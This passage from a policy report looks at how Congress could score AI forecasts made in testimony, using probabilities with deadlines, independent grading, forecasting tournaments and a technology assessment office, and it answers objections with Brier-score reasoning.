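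| State of AI Report | An event and a deadline, usually with no probability | The forecasters | Hit, partial hit or miss |
| Metaculus, scored by Open Philanthropy | A range of values with probabilities | The organisers | Logarithmic score of the combined forecast |
| 2022 tournament, scored by the Forecasting Research Institute | Probabilities and quantities | The organisers | Accuracy relative to other participants |
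| Testimony, 2023 to 2025 | Mostly words, often with no deadline | Senators and witnesses, in conversation | Verdicts such as "held" and "failed" |

The difficulty of the questions matters most when judging a hit rate. The State of AI Report's forecasters aim for events that are unlikely in any given year, and 48% of their forecasts were full hits. If each event had a 20% chance, getting nearly half of them right would be remarkable. A witness who predicted that AI would "change every job" made a much safer forecast.

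Combining forecasts also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was more accurate than the typical member's by roughly one standard deviation, whereas a senator questioning Marcus or Amodei hears only one person's forecasts. Finally, most of the outside questions concern benchmarks, which have published results, while senators mainly wanted to know about attacks, elections and jobs.

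### Proposals for keeping track

The advice witnesses gave Congress was seldom about their own forecasts. When Hawley asked for one or two recommendations at the end of the July 2023 hearing, Russell wanted a new agency and the power to remove dangerous systems from the market, Bengio wanted more spending on safety, and Amodei wanted testing. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended the September 2024 hearing, lists recommendations on whistleblowers, research funding, independent testing and licences for engineers. None of these would involve checking what witnesses had predicted. The ideas below come mainly from intelligence analysis, forecasting research and Congress's history, and would have to be adapted to testimony.

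**Probabilities and deadlines.** American intelligence analysts already have to address the likelihood and timing of what they predict, and Tetlock and Gardner recommend the same for public forecasters. A committee could ask for both in its written questions without changing any rule. It would need to word the question the same way for every witness, because wording can affect the answers. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years, but those who were asked for its chance of existing within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

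The State of AI Report has sensible rules for a public register of forecasts. Its editors never change a prediction after publication, and they give a reason for every verdict. They also grade their own predictions, and warn readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. A committee's staff would have a similar conflict of interest because they work for politicians who invited the witnesses, so someone outside the committee should decide the verdicts. The choice of forecasts matters as much as who grades them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had settled five of its 12 forecasts by August and counted one as correct, but it collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less careful than most.

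When a forecast's deadline passes, a committee could hold a return hearing and go through the earlier transcript with the witness who made the forecast. Hawley did this with Altman's words, but Altman was not the witness. In July 2023, Amodei proposed something similar for safety tests. He wanted the process to have "some living element", so that regulators could drop tests they learned did not work.

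In 2011 the research arm of the American intelligence agencies began a four-year forecasting tournament on world events, which Matheny helped to run before he testified about AI. A committee could commission forecasts on the same questions it asks witnesses. Prize money alone may not produce good forecasts, since the Metaculus forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for did only slightly better than chance.

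Tournaments used to be slow and expensive, but AI may change that. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds the results more consistent with a tie. Legislatures need conditional forecasts to know what a bill would do, and Alexander lists these as an open problem. xAI and Google DeepMind entered systems in the ForecastBench comparison, so a committee that used those systems would be relying on AI companies for forecasts about their own industry.

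**A technology assessment office.** Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when lawmakers stopped funding it. The office wrote long studies for committees and could have compared witnesses' claims with evidence. House appropriators tried to restart it in 2019 with $6 million, but the funding was never enacted. At a September 2024 hearing, Durbin asked how government could regulate an industry without a team to match the industry's own. He had met a man at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose job was to try to prove that a private company's quantum computing effort did not work. Nobody at the hearing described an equivalent for AI, though Mitchell, in reply, suggested that the government fund research that companies neglect.

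Mitchell also suggested that before building a system, developers should do research "to inform predictions on what the system will be like". This would help any of these schemes. If developers had to file those predictions, an assessment office could compare them with the finished model within a year or two, much sooner than it could settle most forecasts in testimony.

### Objections

Witnesses may give vaguer forecasts if they know someone will score them. An executive's lawyers would probably prefer "significant risk" to "20%", and a witness can decline to give a number. But most testimony is already too vague to score, so little precision would be lost. A committee that asked every witness for a probability could at least see who refused. It should accept "I don't know", because a made-up number would be worse than none.

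Scoring could also reward people for predicting that nothing will happen. The State of AI Report says that such forecasts "would score well and say nothing". In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

The usual remedy is to compare each witness with a baseline forecast for the same event. Suppose forecasters in a tournament put the chance of an attack at 2% and a witness puts it at 20%. If the attack happens, the witness's Brier score is better by 0.32 (0.64 against 0.96). If it does not, the witness's score is worse by only 0.04. The witness does better on average if the true chance is above 11%, so someone with good reason for alarm has an incentive to say so. A witness who repeats the baseline scores the same as the baseline and gets no credit.

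The objection about warnings is harder to answer. A witness may give a date to make legislators act, and Amodei said he named 2025 and 2026 "to focus people's minds". If Congress acts and the danger passes, a careless scorer will mark the warning as failed, and the next witness may keep quiet. A committee can reduce this problem by asking for two probabilities, one if Congress passes a particular law and one if it does not, and scoring only the one whose condition is met. The law's benefit would remain untested, as with Bengio's factor of a hundred, but a scorer could no longer treat a successful warning as a mistake.

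Even a perfect register might not show whom to believe about the largest dangers. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy about the near future and their views on existential risks were all close to zero. A legislator could therefore use a witness's record to judge how far to trust a forecast about hacking tests or company revenue in two years' time, but would have much less reason to rely on that record when the same witness gave a probability of human extinction by 2100.
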